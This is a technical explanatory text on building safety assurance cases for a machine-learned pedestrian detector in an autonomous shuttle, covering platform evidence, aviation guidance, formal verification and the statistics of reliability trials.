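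Researchers have proposed several ways to reduce this gap. Shahbeigi and Hawkins discuss one of them, Salay and Czarnecki's partial specification, in which developers state some properties of a concept without defining it completely. For example, they can represent a person's body as a jointed wire frame. The shuttle's developers could also require that a person detected in one image be detected in the next unless something hides them. They could check this rule on unlabeled recordings, but a detector that missed the person in every image would satisfy it.

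*Toward requirements specification for machine-learned components* proposes extracting a benchmark for hard-to-specify concepts such as "pedestrian" and using it to find gaps in a dataset and a trained model. If the benchmark included people on crutches and the training images did not, the developers would know to collect images of them. The benchmark's value depends on its source. If the source seldom mentions people in carnival costumes, the benchmark will not show developers that the dataset lacks them.

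Another approach uses human eyesight as the standard. According to Shahbeigi and Hawkins, Hu and colleagues argue that if a human driver can detect an object after a change to the image, a learned component should detect it too. A later paper by Hu and colleagues, *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, uses changes that do not affect human performance to set reliability requirements for vision components. Developers can then decide how much blur or darkness the detector must tolerate by showing altered images to people, without having to define a pedestrian. But the requirement covers only conditions in which people can see. It would not apply in fog too thick for a driver to see anyone, although the shuttle could still hit someone. The developers would need a separate requirement that the shuttle slows down or stays in the depot.

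All of these methods depend partly on human judgement, and people are inconsistent. Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite an experiment by Kulesza and colleagues in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and on average only 81% of their labels matched. Labelling people in photographs is probably easier, but some disagreement will remain. How much it matters depends on the miss rate that the developers have to verify. If 1% of the labels are doubtful, they can still tell whether a detector misses fewer than 27.5% of people. If the limit is 2.5 in a million, there are 4,000 doubtful labels for every permitted miss, and the test result depends on how the labellers decided them. The vagueness of "pedestrian" is therefore a serious obstacle unless the detector's misses are largely independent.

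The developers could also choose a requirement that is easier to specify, such as stopping for any solid object more than 30 centimetres tall in the shuttle's path. Nobody would then need to decide whether a shape under a blanket was a person, and the requirement would cover carnival costumes and cardboard boxes without listing them. Some cases would still be unclear, such as a low branch or a person lying flat. The shuttle would also brake for empty boxes, so the developers would have to weigh the protection of people outside against the risk to passengers standing inside.

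## The platform subcase: evidence about code, tools and hardware

The developers will probably collect most of their evidence about the detector by running the trained network on a workstation. The platform subcase has to show that the shuttle's computer runs the same network, on time and without corruption. It must also show that the developers can trust the programs that trained and tested the network.

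An error in a training program usually weakens the argument less than an error in a testing program. If a mistake in the training program makes the network worse at finding children, tests may still reveal the weakness, unless it is very rare, because they measure the network however it was trained. But if the program that scores the tests counts a box around a lamp post as a detected child, the report will look good, and more tests with the same program will not correct it. The developers would have to check the scoring another way, such as by going through a few hundred images by hand.

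### A static analysis of YOLO

In their 2020 study, Bloomfield and colleagues tried static analysis, which examines a program without running it, on the source code of YOLO (You Only Look Once), a publicly available neural network that detects objects in images. Their partners had used YOLO in an early prototype of a speed control system for a golf buggy, a vehicle somewhat like the shuttle. The analysts used Polyspace Bug Finder, a commercial tool that many developers of high-integrity software use to look for potential bugs.

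They analysed code in C and C++: the program that loads the weights and classifies an image, the libraries for training, image handling and matrix arithmetic, and third-party code for Nvidia graphics processors and a webcam. The table lists the main kinds of fault the tool reported, each with an invented consequence for the shuttle.

| Potential fault | What might happen in the shuttle |
|---|---|
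| The program opens files without closing them and reserves memory without releasing it. | The detector works all morning and crashes in the afternoon. |
| The program releases memory without checking that it may do so. | The network runs with weights that are wrong but look plausible. |
| The training code may divide by zero. | Training crashes, if the network goes on learning in service. |
| Two parts of the program use the same stored image at once. | The detector receives the top half of one image and the bottom half of the next. |
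| The program handles files and stored data insecurely. | An intruder overwrites part of the detector's memory. |

The code also broke mandatory rules in MISRA's guidelines for writing C. One result was that a damaged configuration file could make the program behave unpredictably.

The wrong weights are probably the most serious of these for an assurance case, because they are harder to notice than a crash. A detector with a few thousand altered weights would keep sending marks on time and might still find most people.

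Bloomfield and colleagues thought changes to the code could make it more robust without altering what it does. They also suggested that a vehicle using YOLO should check that YOLO is still running and respond safely if it stops, and that the vehicle's decision-making part should allow for corrupted images. With the revised rule of two marks in three images, the shuttle's planner could tolerate one mixed-up image but not a series of them. None of these measures would detect the wrong weights, but the developers could do so by computing a checksum (a short number that almost always changes if the data change) from the weights in memory and comparing it with the tested file's checksum whenever the shuttle starts and at intervals during the day.

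The study's authors call it preliminary. It showed that a standard tool can analyse the software around a neural network and find things worth fixing, but not that any of the faults had occurred in use or had made YOLO miss an object. The authors had not yet traced which functions the faults affected, and they left open whether mathematical errors in the training code had altered the network. They examined the code for the webcam and its live display as if a vehicle might use it, although it was written for a demonstration. The published account doesn't count the faults, so readers can't use it to judge whether YOLO was worse than other open-source C code of its time.

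Tracing the effects would have been hard in any case. When a conventional program reads beyond the end of an array, an engineer can usually work out what the array was for and what the mistake could do. In a neural network, the stray value may enter a matrix multiplication with thousands of others, where it may change nothing or make the system miss a cyclist. Bloomfield and colleagues cite a robotics system in which a "not a number" error, the result of an impossible calculation, could cause uncontrolled acceleration. The same error could be harder to notice in the shuttle's detector. A comparison with "not a number" is always false, so a person's score would never exceed the threshold, and the detector would report that the road was empty.

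### Python

Developers train most networks with frameworks such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, which they control from Python. In C, a programmer declares the type of each variable, and the compiler can reject many misuses before the program runs. Python is dynamically typed, so the same name can refer to a number and later to a piece of text. Suppose the shuttle's developers double the size of their training images and therefore double the coordinates of every box. If the program has read the coordinate 12 as text, Python repeats the text to give 1212, which puts the box in the wrong place without reporting an error.

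In 2020 Bloomfield and colleagues found no static analysis or formal verification for Python beyond linters, which check for simple mistakes. They explained that safety engineers had avoided such languages, which left little incentive to build the tools, and that the exact meaning of Python programs had never been fully defined. Programmers can add type hints, which separate checking tools can use, but Python itself ignores them when a program runs. They recommended researching new techniques and, until suitable tools existed, rewriting any safety-critical software in the vehicle in a language that engineers can verify.

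They also thought Python was immune to overflow, which happens when a result is too large for the space reserved for it. Python's own whole numbers are immune, but the frameworks do most of their arithmetic in compiled libraries that use fixed-size numbers, which can overflow.

A more recent approach in aviation reduces the problem by keeping Python out of the vehicle. Engineers export the trained network to a format that does not depend on the training framework, such as ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), and build the vehicle's program from that. Python is then used only to prepare data, to train and export the network, and perhaps to score tests. A crash during this work only delays the developers. Silent errors, like the misplaced box, still matter, so the platform subcase needs evidence against them.

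### Between the workstation and the shuttle

The network in the shuttle differs from the trained one even if every program is free of bugs. EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, describes the steps from the trained network to the installed one in *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024), the second issue of its concept paper. The developers freeze the weights and remove the parts used only for training. They convert the network to a format that the target computer can read. They may then optimise it, for example by using simpler arithmetic or by replacing a calculation with an equivalent one with fewer multiplications. Finally, they turn it into software or hardware for a particular chip.

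"Equivalent" here means mathematically equivalent. Computers round their results, so the order of operations can change the answer. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits can get two different answers when it adds 1000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1000 + 4, it rounds 1004 to 1000, and adding the second 4 gives 1000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010. Real processors keep more digits, but a neural network performs billions of such additions, and a compiler may reorder them to save time.

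*Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) distinguishes four levels at which engineers can specify a network. Its authors, Valot, Fabre and colleagues, work at Airbus Helicopters and ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory.

| Level | What the specification fixes | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The mathematical functions, on exact numbers | Number format, order and rounding |
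| 1 | The number format, such as whole numbers from −128 to 127, and what happens when a result falls outside it | Order and rounding |
| 2 | The order of every elementary operation, and the approximations used for functions such as exponentials | Details of rounding inside the processor |
| 3 | Which part of the processor performs each operation, where it stores the result and how it rounds | Nothing: the outputs agree to the last bit |

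At level 3, the platform claim g(x) = f(x) holds exactly. Reaching this level takes a lot of work, because the engineers would have to reconstruct everything the training framework does and reproduce it on the vehicle's computer. According to Valot and colleagues, the work would apply only to one version of the framework, and frameworks change regularly. Most developers will therefore have to replace the equality with a tolerance and show that differences within it are harmless.

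### Two models in aviation guidance

EASA calls the network that comes out of training the "trained model" and the one that runs on the target computer the "inference model". Engineers traditionally draw development as a V that goes down from requirements to code and back up through testing. *CoDANN II* (2021), from a joint project between EASA and the avionics company Daedalean, uses a W instead. Developers verify the network after training, in the middle of the W, and again after implementing it.

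Under the 2024 guidance, applicants must state in advance how far the outputs of the two models may differ. They must identify every conversion and optimisation and confirm that none changes the model's behaviour by more than this tolerance. If an optimisation affects behaviour or performance, the developers return it to the learning process and verify the altered network there.

This gives a workable rule for the boundary between the two subcases. If the shuttle's developers store the weights as 8-bit numbers and the scores shift by no more than the agreed 0.02, the change belongs to the platform subcase. If the scores shift by up to 0.2, the 8-bit network is in effect a new learned function, so it becomes f, and the algorithm subcase has to start from it. Without such a rule, the algorithm team could test the original network while the platform team assumed that someone else was responsible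 for the loss of accuracy.

EASA also expects applicants to run the test data through the inference model, to check that the model tolerates noise and adverse conditions, and to test it first on the target computer and then connected to its real sensors. Applicants who carry out the complete verification on the target computer do not have to analyse how that computer differs from the training computer.

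For the shuttle, this may be the most convincing option. At ten images a second, one shuttle computer would process a million test images in about 28 hours, and the results would apply directly to g. The developers would have to repeat the run after every change of chip, compiler or network. They would still need the comparison with f for anything they learned by studying the trained network itself, such as its reliance on the pavement under people's feet.

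### An allowance for the difference

Valot and colleagues propose a way to avoid repeating all the tests. Let t(x) be the right answer for an input x, and suppose a requirement limits some measure of error to R. The engineers set aside part of R as an allowance b for the implementation and find a margin ε such that:

*If the trained network's error is at most R − b, and f(x) and g(x) never differ by more than ε, then the deployed network's error is at most R.*

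For the largest error on any input, the allowance is simple. The distance from g(x) to t(x) cannot exceed the distance from g(x) to f(x) plus the distance from f(x) to t(x), so b = ε. If the detector must place every person within 0.5 metres of their true position, and the shuttle's computer may shift the result by 0.05 metres, the trained network has to achieve 0.45. (These numbers and those below are illustrative.)

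Other measures need other formulas, and one of those in the paper looks as if it gives too small an allowance. For the mean squared error, Valot and colleagues give an allowance of ε² + 2ε|B|, where B is the trained network's average error. Suppose the network places one person 1 metre too far to the left and another 1 metre too far to the right. The errors cancel, so B is 0, and with ε = 0.1 the allowance is only 0.01. But the shuttle's computer could shift both estimated positions another 0.1 metres outward. The mean squared error would then rise from 1 to 1.21, an increase of 0.21, which is 21 times the allowance. Replacing |B| with the average size of the errors, which is 1 here, gives the correct allowance of 0.21. The paper's formula works when the computer shifts every result by the same amount in the same direction, but rounding errors seldom do this.

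Testers usually score an object detector's predicted box by dividing the area it shares with the true box by the total area the two cover. They often count the object as found only if the result exceeds 50%. A box 40 pixels wide that sits 12 pixels too far to one side scores 54%. If the deployed network moves it 2 pixels further, the score falls to 48% and a person who had been detected is missed. Valot and colleagues therefore move the corners of each box by the margin in the worst direction and count the detections that would remain.

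They report that models built in this way for several industrial uses could keep the required properties even at reduced precision or on embedded hardware. But the method compares f and g on a set of test inputs, and the platform claim covers every image the camera will take. To extend the result to unseen images, the developers need a mathematical bound on the rounding error or an argument that the test images are typical. EASA expects that developers will need specific methods, such as formal verification, to show that a model's properties are preserved.

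The shift can also cause clusters of misses, which an average would not reveal. A man in a grey coat at dusk may score between 0.50 and 0.51 in ten images in a row, and if the shuttle's computer lowers each score by 0.02, it misses him in all ten. The comparison between f and g should therefore use sequences of images and include a search for people whose scores stay close to the threshold.

### Results that do not repeat

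So far, g has been a function that gives one output for each image. In a study of aircraft braking, Pai also separates the learned model from the component that implements it, and calls a model that has stopped learning deterministic because the same input always produces the same response. This is true of the mathematical function, but a graphics processor (GPU) may divide a long addition among many small units and combine the partial sums in whatever order they arrive. The rounding depends on that order, so the same image can produce slightly different scores on two runs.

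The claim g(x) = f(x) then makes no sense as written. The developers must instead claim that, for every image x, every output the computer can produce lies within the tolerance of f(x). A single comparison run cannot support this claim, because it samples only one of the possible orders of addition. Repeated runs help a little. Forcing the processor to add in a fixed order gives better evidence, but it may slow the detector, and the platform subcase must also show that the detector processes each image within 0.1 seconds.

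Timing is a separate difficulty. EASA expects existing aviation guidance to cover conventional software, multicore processors and several types of chip, but not GPUs. Programs on a GPU can interfere with one another in very complex ways, and the sequence of operations may be unpredictable, so EASA says such hardware will need specific guidance. In the shuttle, the detector could meet its time limit in every laboratory test and still exceed it when the planner is busy, because both run on one computer.

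SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) presents a draft standard from the two aviation standards bodies' joint committee. It treats the hardware more simply, classifying the hardware that supports a learned component, including graphics processors, as random hardware. Presumably this means that engineers assign it a probability of failure. That approach suits a memory chip that wears out, but it suits interference less well, because a delay that occurs whenever the pavement is crowded would recur on every shuttle in the fleet in the same conditions.

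### Drafts and deadlines

The draft standard, ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE, requires developers to write a description of the learned model after training. According to Valot and colleagues, the description contains every operation in the network and the rules for combining them, and omits anything that concerns only training, so that implementation can start from a complete specification. Reviewers can then check the code against the description, which they could not otherwise do for a learned function. But the description specifies what the network computes, so if the trained network cannot recognise wheelchairs, code that matches the description exactly will not recognise them either. The committee says that a deployed model is software and is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, where "correct" must mean faithful to the description.

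None of this guidance was final in the autumn of 2026. In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments and hoped to publish in June 2026. In October 2026 the page of EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group responsible, still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December.

In November 2025 EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, a set of detailed specifications on trustworthiness that respond to the EU's AI Act. Comments closed in March 2026, and by September EASA had still not responded to them, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A planned second proposal would apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. EASA (2026) also released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and other techniques, as well as more advanced automation. Consultation on it ended on 12 August.

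When it appears, the first issue of ED-324 will cover only networks that learn from labelled data before entering service, and only functions whose failure has at most "major" effects, the middle of aviation's severity scale. A detector whose failure can kill a pedestrian would probably fall outside its scope. The shuttle's developers could use its methods, but conforming to it would not be evidence that those methods are strict enough for their vehicle.

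### From objectives to a subcase

In their 2021 templates, Bloomfield and colleagues treat the platform as a separate subcase but leave it undeveloped. In their template for a learned sensor, the argument rests on trials and on how the developers built the component. EASA and the ED-324 committee have since worked out much of what the platform subcase would contain, particularly on the step from the trained model to the deployed one, but mainly as objectives for applicants to meet. To use these objectives in an assurance case, an author has to restate them as claims, for example that the scores shift by at most 0.02, and add the side claim that these claims together establish that the detector in the shuttle is equivalent to the tested one.

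What the developers buy determines how much of the subcase they can write themselves. EASA distinguishes purchased models that the applicant still has to convert from those that arrive already implemented and verified on a target computer. The shuttle's developers retrained another company's network, so they control the conversion and can measure the shift in the scores. With a finished unit, they would depend on the supplier's tests, which may have used a different computer. They would also have to analyse what else the model can do and prepare to switch off the functions they do not use, because identifying dogs, traffic lights and umbrellas may take time that the shuttle needs for finding people.

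## The algorithm subcase: evidence about the learned function

Even if the shuttle's computer faithfully reproduces the tested network, the developers have to show that the network detects people. From the number of collisions they accept, they derive a limit of 2.5 failures per million encounters. An encounter is one person in the shuttle's path, and the detector fails if it misses that person in all ten available images. The shuttle's figures in this section are again illustrative.

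### Two lines of support

In their 2021 template for a learned sensor, Bloomfield and colleagues first set aside everything that does not depend on learning, such as how the sensor performs in heat and damp. Engineers can test these properties with ordinary bench tests. The remaining claim is that the component meets its object recognition requirements. Two lines of evidence support this claim, one about how the developers built the component and one about how it behaved in simulated and real trials.

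The development line contains claims that the algorithm is suitable, the data are adequate and the training was sound. It also contains a claim about tools, which belongs to the platform subcase. Published papers and earlier use can support the choice of a type of network, but the developers also have to justify their particular version of it. For training, they have to show that they defined an adequate process, that competent staff followed it, and that it produced the right results. Typical defeaters are poisoned data and a network that has learned mainly irrelevant features, such as the pavement under people's feet.

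Trials range from full simulation to public roads. In simulation, the developers can send a child in front of the shuttle a thousand times without endangering anyone, and repeat each run exactly. But the simulated child may not look like a real one. The developers can make the test more realistic by running the shuttle's own computer on simulated scenes, or by driving the shuttle on a test track. Public roads provide real images and events the developers didn't anticipate, but they can't control what happens there and can rarely repeat it.

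Even when test images are real, good results from another town are weak evidence for the shuttle's route. Bloomfield and colleagues cite a traffic light detector that scored 0.85 on German test images, 0.51 on American ones and 0.55 on Brazilian ones, although its training images came from all three countries. The score is average precision, which takes account of both misses and false alarms.

Trials of a whole vehicle can also hide failures of the detector. California requires companies to report each time a test vehicle's automation gives up control or its driver takes over. The reports do not reliably show which component was at fault, and they may omit a sensor failure that another part of the vehicle corrected. The shuttle's developers would have to record the detector's output during trials and compare it with the people who were there.

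A side claim is that the two lines together give enough confidence in the detector. Bloomfield and colleagues call it extremely important and technically challenging. The lines are hard to combine because a trial produces a count of failures, whereas evidence such as "competent staff trained the network on varied images" is qualitative. They suggest conservative Bayesian inference, which turns the development evidence into a starting belief about the failure rate and updates that belief with the trial results.

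### From data to deployment

Stages 3 to 6 of AMLAS describe much of the evidence that both lines need.

| Stage | Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 3. Data | The data used to develop and verify the model are sufficient. | Reasons for the data requirements, a log of how the team produced the data, and checks against the requirements |
| 4. Learning | The developers built the model in a sufficient way. | Results on internal test data, and a log of the choices of model, settings and process |
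| 5. Verification | The model meets each safety requirement on inputs that were absent from development. | Test results, formal proofs or both, and a log showing that verification was independent |
| 6. Deployment | The component meets its allocated requirements within the system, and continues to do so in operation. | Tests of the whole system in defined scenarios, and a log of the errors to expect |

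In stage 3, the developers write requirements for the data's relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. AMLAS illustrates the difficulty of completeness with a system that recognises 43 types of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight levels of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. According to the guidance, most practical systems cannot cover every combination, but developers should find the gaps and explain why they are tolerable. A lack of balance can be harder to notice. In another example, a model for predicting kidney failure was trained on the records of patients of whom 93.6% were men, so its impressive overall results might not apply to women.

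The accuracy of the data includes the accuracy of its labels. If the detector has to place people within 50 centimetres of their true position, the labellers need a rule for which part of a person marks that position, such as the edge nearest the road. In a study of eye disease cited in AMLAS, the same model made 30% fewer errors when three specialists settled their disagreements about labels by discussion instead of by majority vote.

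Good data cannot guarantee a good model, so the stage 3 claim is only that the data make one possible. In stage 4, the developers train candidate models and compare them on internal test data. If the shuttle's network often misses people in bright sunlight, they may go back and collect more sunny images. They cannot fix the problem by correcting a line of code, as they might in a conventional program.

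Stage 5 uses verification data that the developers have never seen, because developers who know which image caused a failure can usually find a model that handles that image without fixing the wider weakness. The verification team tries to make the model fail in realistic ways, looking for rare combinations such as a car using full headlights in fog on an icy road while another approaches on the wrong side.

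This is a good way to find faults, but it cannot measure how often the detector will fail in service. If half the verification images show fog, the miss rate will probably be much higher than on the shuttle's route. If the team forgets to include people in dark clothing, the measured rate could be too low. The developers therefore need a second hidden set, drawn at random from the conditions on the route.

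In stage 6, the developers test the component inside the vehicle. They can also use a shadow deployment, in which the new system processes real inputs while an established system remains in control. If they do some of the testing in a simulator, they must show that the simulator represents the vehicle and its surroundings well enough.

AMLAS and the sensor template use development evidence differently. In AMLAS, verification shows that the model meets its requirements, while the arguments about data and learning give reasons to trust the model and data that verification relies on. In the template, the development evidence and the trials both support the claim about the detector. A well-run development process might then make up for a trial that is too small, if the side claim can justify this.

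### Robustness at a point

Formal verification can provide evidence that testing cannot, because a proof may cover infinitely many inputs. By 2020, most researchers who tried to verify neural networks had concentrated on pointwise robustness. Let f(x) be the class that a network gives to an input x, such as "person" or "no person" for part of an image. Let d(x, y) be a measure of the distance between two inputs, and η a chosen limit. The network is robust at x if

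f(y) = f(x) for every input y such that d(x, y) ≤ η.

In other words, no change smaller than the limit alters the network's answer. Early methods worked only for small networks. The network in one case study had fewer than a dozen hidden neurons, the units between its input and output. A later method handled six layers with hundreds of neurons, but assumed that only some of them mattered for each input.

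In their 2020 study, Bloomfield and colleagues could find no claim in an autonomous system's safety case that pointwise robustness would support. One reason is that each proof covers only images close to a particular one, and nobody can list in advance all the images a camera will take. Proofs of robustness around 10,000 photographs would not cover an image that is not close to any of them.

Another weakness is that the measure of distance corresponds poorly to what people see. Suppose the shuttle's camera shifts sideways by the width of one pixel. A person would not notice, but a pixel at the edge of a dark coat might change from 0.2 to 0.8 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. AMLAS gives the example of a network that is robust if pixel values change by less than 0.06. The change at the edge of the coat is ten times that limit, so the proof would not cover it. The shuttle's operator would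 also learn little from the proof about how the network behaves in rain.

Research on pointwise robustness also assumes an unusual attacker, one who wants to alter an image without anyone noticing. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can simply cover the sign. A network can also be pointwise robust, or locally robust in general, and still be consistently wrong.

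The proofs are still useful to developers despite these objections. A failed proof often comes with a counterexample, which may reveal a weakness they can try to correct. But this helps them improve the detector more than it supports a claim about how well the detector works.

### A network with a specification

Bloomfield and colleagues were more hopeful about ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Engineers had already implemented it without machine learning, as a large table that converts sensor measurements into advice. Researchers then used a tool called Reluplex to verify a neural network version. They could check it against the system's existing functional requirements, which have the form:

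*For every input x in region A, the advice f(x) belongs to set B.*

Region A might contain every situation in which another aircraft is close and approaching from the left, and B might contain the turns that are acceptable in those situations. According to AMLAS, the result shows that the regions where the system gives an alert are uniform and contain no inconsistent alerts. Such a proof supports a claim that the safety case needs, because A and B come from what the system is supposed to do. Pointwise robustness instead uses the region around a chosen input.

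For the shuttle's detector, A would have to contain every image that shows a person in the shuttle's path. Nobody can describe that set as a list of constraints on pixels, so Bloomfield and colleagues thought learned planning easier to verify than vision. If the shuttle's planner were a neural network, its developers could try to prove that it always orders a stop after the required number of marks.

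That judgement dates from 2020, and a year later AMLAS noted that the number of formal methods for learned models was growing rapidly. Tools that can handle larger networks make it easier to prove a property, but someone must state the property first.

### Weighting inputs by how often they occur

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, by Dong, Zhao, Huang and colleagues, is more favourable to local robustness. It combines robustness evidence with an operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in service.

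The idea is to divide the possible inputs into small regions, or cells. Let wᵢ be the chance that an input in service falls in cell i, and let λᵢ be the chance that the network gives a wrong answer for an input from that cell. The chance of a wrong answer for a random input is then

λ = w₁λ₁ + w₂λ₂ + … + wₘλₘ.

Developers can estimate λᵢ by testing or verifying the network around a known image, provided they compare its answers with the right answer and not just with each other. Suppose 90% of the shuttle's images of people come from clear conditions, in which the network misses 1%; 9% come from rain, in which it misses 5%; and 1% come from low sun, in which it misses 40%. The overall miss rate is 0.9% + 0.45% + 0.4% = 1.75%. Low sun accounts for nearly a quarter of the misses but only 1% of the images.

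This calculation answers part of the objection to pointwise robustness. The developers have to predict only how often images of each kind will occur, rather than every individual image, and the result is a failure probability that the safety case can use. A year after their criticism, Bloomfield and colleagues pointed to related work that uses formal verification of robustness as part of the evidence for an initial belief about reliability. Successful operation then strengthens that belief.

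Cells small enough for a robustness check to cover are too numerous to test. There are more than 10³⁰ possible black-and-white images of just 10 by 10 pixels, and the shuttle's images are far larger, so almost none of these cells will contain a test image. The developers must then assume that the network works about as well in the untested cells, which is close to what they wanted to prove. They also have to estimate the weights from recordings, which contain few examples of rare conditions.

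The formula also gives a rate per image, whereas the shuttle's limit concerns encounters. Results for software that tracks pedestrians through video suggest that converting a per-image rate into a per-encounter rate is risky. On a public benchmark cited by Bloomfield and colleagues, one such tracker missed about 24% of the individual appearances of people and lost track of 22% of the people for most of the time they were in view. If the misses had been independent, it would very rarely have lost anyone for most of a long sequence. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that detectors may miss the same objects in image after image. The tracking software may also have contributed.

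### Larger cells: weather and time of day

Herd and colleagues avoid tiny cells in their CUBICS method by dividing inputs according to conditions that people can recognise, such as weather and time of day. If the detector finds r people in one of these situations and misses s, its estimated chance of finding a person there is

(r + aW) / (r + s + W),

where a is an initial guess and W is the weight given to that guess. The method also reports an uncertainty of W / (r + s + W), which shrinks as evidence accumulates. The 25% estimate for fog at dawn or dusk comes from 5 people found and 17 missed, with a = 0.5 and W = 2, which gives 6/24 and an uncertainty of 0.083. The only truck in the test images of foggy nights was missed. A simple success rate would be 0%, but the method gives 33% with an uncertainty of 0.67, which warns the developers that they know almost nothing about foggy nights.

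The initial guess affects the estimate only where evidence is scarce. Changing it from 0.1 to 0.9 raised the fog estimate from about 22% to 28%, but the estimate for clear daylight, with 4,242 people, stayed at 65%.

Herd and colleagues first tried the method on 5,000 simulated events in eight situations with known failure rates, and the estimates approached the true values. This shows that the calculation works when its assumptions hold. On the real driving images, combining the situations gave the same overall figure as pooling all the results, but with about 21 times the uncertainty. The two figures should match if the situation frequencies come from the same images as the results.

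The method is more useful when the frequencies come from somewhere else. Suppose 60% of the encounters on the shuttle's route happen in clear daylight, 30% on rainy nights and 10% in fog at dawn or dusk. The detector finds an estimated 65%, 58% and 25% of people in single images under these conditions, so the expected share found overall falls to 59%. The developers can make this correction without collecting new test images, although they still need more foggy ones to trust the 25%.

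The situations have to be recorded correctly. When Herd and colleagues deliberately assigned some clear-day results to fog, the fog estimate rose, and misassigning even a small proportion had a visible effect. The number of situations also grows quickly as conditions are added. Ten conditions with three possible values each would produce 59,049 situations. Failures may still cluster within a situation, for instance among people in dark clothing at night, and the method treats missing a nearby pedestrian the same as missing a distant one. The developers also have to notice if performance changes over time, since old results count as much as new ones.

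### 1.2 million encounters

Suppose the developers want to show by trial alone that the detector fails in at most 2.5 encounters per million. If each encounter fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, they need n to be large enough that a detector exactly at the limit would pass only 5% of the time:

(1 − 0.0000025)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0000025) ≈ 1.2 million.

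The trial must contain 1.2 million encounters without a single failure. If the detector fails once, the developers need about 1.9 million encounters in total. Even a detector ten times better than required, with 0.25 failures per million encounters, has about a one in four chance of failing at least once in 1.2 million.

The shuttle meets two people an hour in its path, so the trial would take 600,000 hours. A fleet of 100 shuttles, each running 12 hours a day, would need 500 days. Every shuttle would need a safety driver on board throughout the trial, because the developers could not yet claim that the detector was good enough.

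Testing on recordings removes the danger, but the test set would still need 1.2 million encounters, or 12 million images at ten per encounter. One shuttle computer could process the images in two weeks. Labelling them at a minute per encounter would take 20,000 hours, or about 12 years of work for one person. A camera in a busy square might record 200 suitable encounters an hour and finish in 6,000 hours, but the square may lack the hedges, railings and parked cars that hide people on the shuttle's route.

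Independence is just as hard to achieve. If the same commuters cross at the same stop every morning in the same coats, the detector may produce the same result for a given commuter nearly every time. Suppose the 1.2 million encounters consist of groups of 20 in which the detector either always succeeds or always fails. The trial then contains only 60,000 independent results, and a perfect score supports a limit of about 50 failures per million, which is 20 times too high.

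Dividing the trial by situation keeps the total from hiding rare conditions, though it does not make the trial smaller. Suppose fog accounts for one encounter in 1,000, and the developers allow it to contribute 0.5 of the 2.5 failures per million. The detector may then fail in up to 500 of every million foggy encounters, and about 6,000 foggy encounters without failure would support that limit. A random sample would need 6 million encounters to include that many, so the developers should film in fog deliberately. The remaining conditions must meet the stricter limit of 2 failures per million, which the developers can support with about 1.5 million encounters without failure. They can be 95% confident in each limit, and so at least 90% confident in both together.

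### Starting from a prior belief

Conservative Bayesian inference may reduce these numbers by using what the developers already know. Let X be the detector's unknown failure rate, and let F be the prior, a distribution that describes how likely each possible rate seemed before the trial. After k failures in n encounters, the probability that X is at most p is

Pr(X ≤ p | k, n) = ∫₀ᵖ xᵏ(1 − x)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dF(x) / ∫₀¹ xᵏ(1 − x)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dF(x).

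The numerator sums over the rates that meet the limit, giving more weight to rates that seemed likely beforehand and that fit the trial results well. The denominator sums over all rates in the same way. Bloomfield and colleagues apply the formula to failures per mile, but it works equally well for encounters.

Nobody could justify a complete prior for a detector. The conservative method needs only a partial one, such as a probability θ that the failure rate is no higher than some value ε. This partial prior may also include a lower bound on the rate. Many complete priors fit this information, and the method uses whichever gives the least confidence in the claim.

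If the trial has no failures and ε is smaller than p, the least favourable prior is easy to find. It places probability θ at ε, the worst rate consistent with the belief, and places the rest just above p, where a clean trial does least to rule it out. The confidence after the trial is then

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

The table shows how many encounters without failure the developers need for 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 2.5 per million, if their prior belief is that it is at most 0.25 per million.

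| Prior belief θ | Encounters needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 million |
| 50% | 1.3 million |
| 90% | 330,000 |
| 95% | None |

A strong prior belief that the detector is adequate shortens the trial by almost three quarters, and an even stronger one makes the trial unnecessary. If the belief is 50% or less, the developers need more encounters than in the ordinary calculation. The ordinary calculation shows how often an inadequate detector would pass the trial, while the Bayesian one shows how likely this detector is to be adequate after passing.

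Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that high prior confidence could reduce testing to a feasible level. For the shuttle, that confidence is hard to justify. Suitable algorithms, varied data and competent staff are reasons to expect a good detector, but they are not obviously better evidence for a failure rate of 0.25 per million than for one of 25 per million. The developers could make a better case if they had built a dozen similar detectors by the same process and knew how those had performed over millions of encounters. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that how to use levels of confidence in an assurance case's calculations is still very much a research topic.

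It also matters which rate the developers' prior belief is about. Suppose they are 90% confident that the rate is at most 2.5 per million, but can't defend a belief about any lower rate. Then ε equals p, and the formula gives a confidence of 90% however many encounters they observe. This is because the worst prior places all the probability at or just above the limit, and no realistic trial can tell those rates apart. A clean trial can raise their confidence only if they have a reason to think that the detector may be clearly better than required.

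The method is therefore conservative only about what the developers leave unstated. If they choose 90% for θ because it makes the trial affordable, the calculation will not reveal the error. Like the ordinary calculation, it also assumes that encounters are independent. The side claim that combines the two lines needs support for both the value of θ and the independence assumption.

### After retraining

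Once the developers retrain the network to recognise people on electric scooters, their trial results describe a version that is no longer in use. For conventional software, engineers can use reliability growth models, which track how often successive versions fail. But a new version can be less reliable than the last, so each one still needs some testing of its own. For learned components, Bloomfield and colleagues think that using results from earlier versions at all is probably infeasible, because nobody can explain the models well enough.

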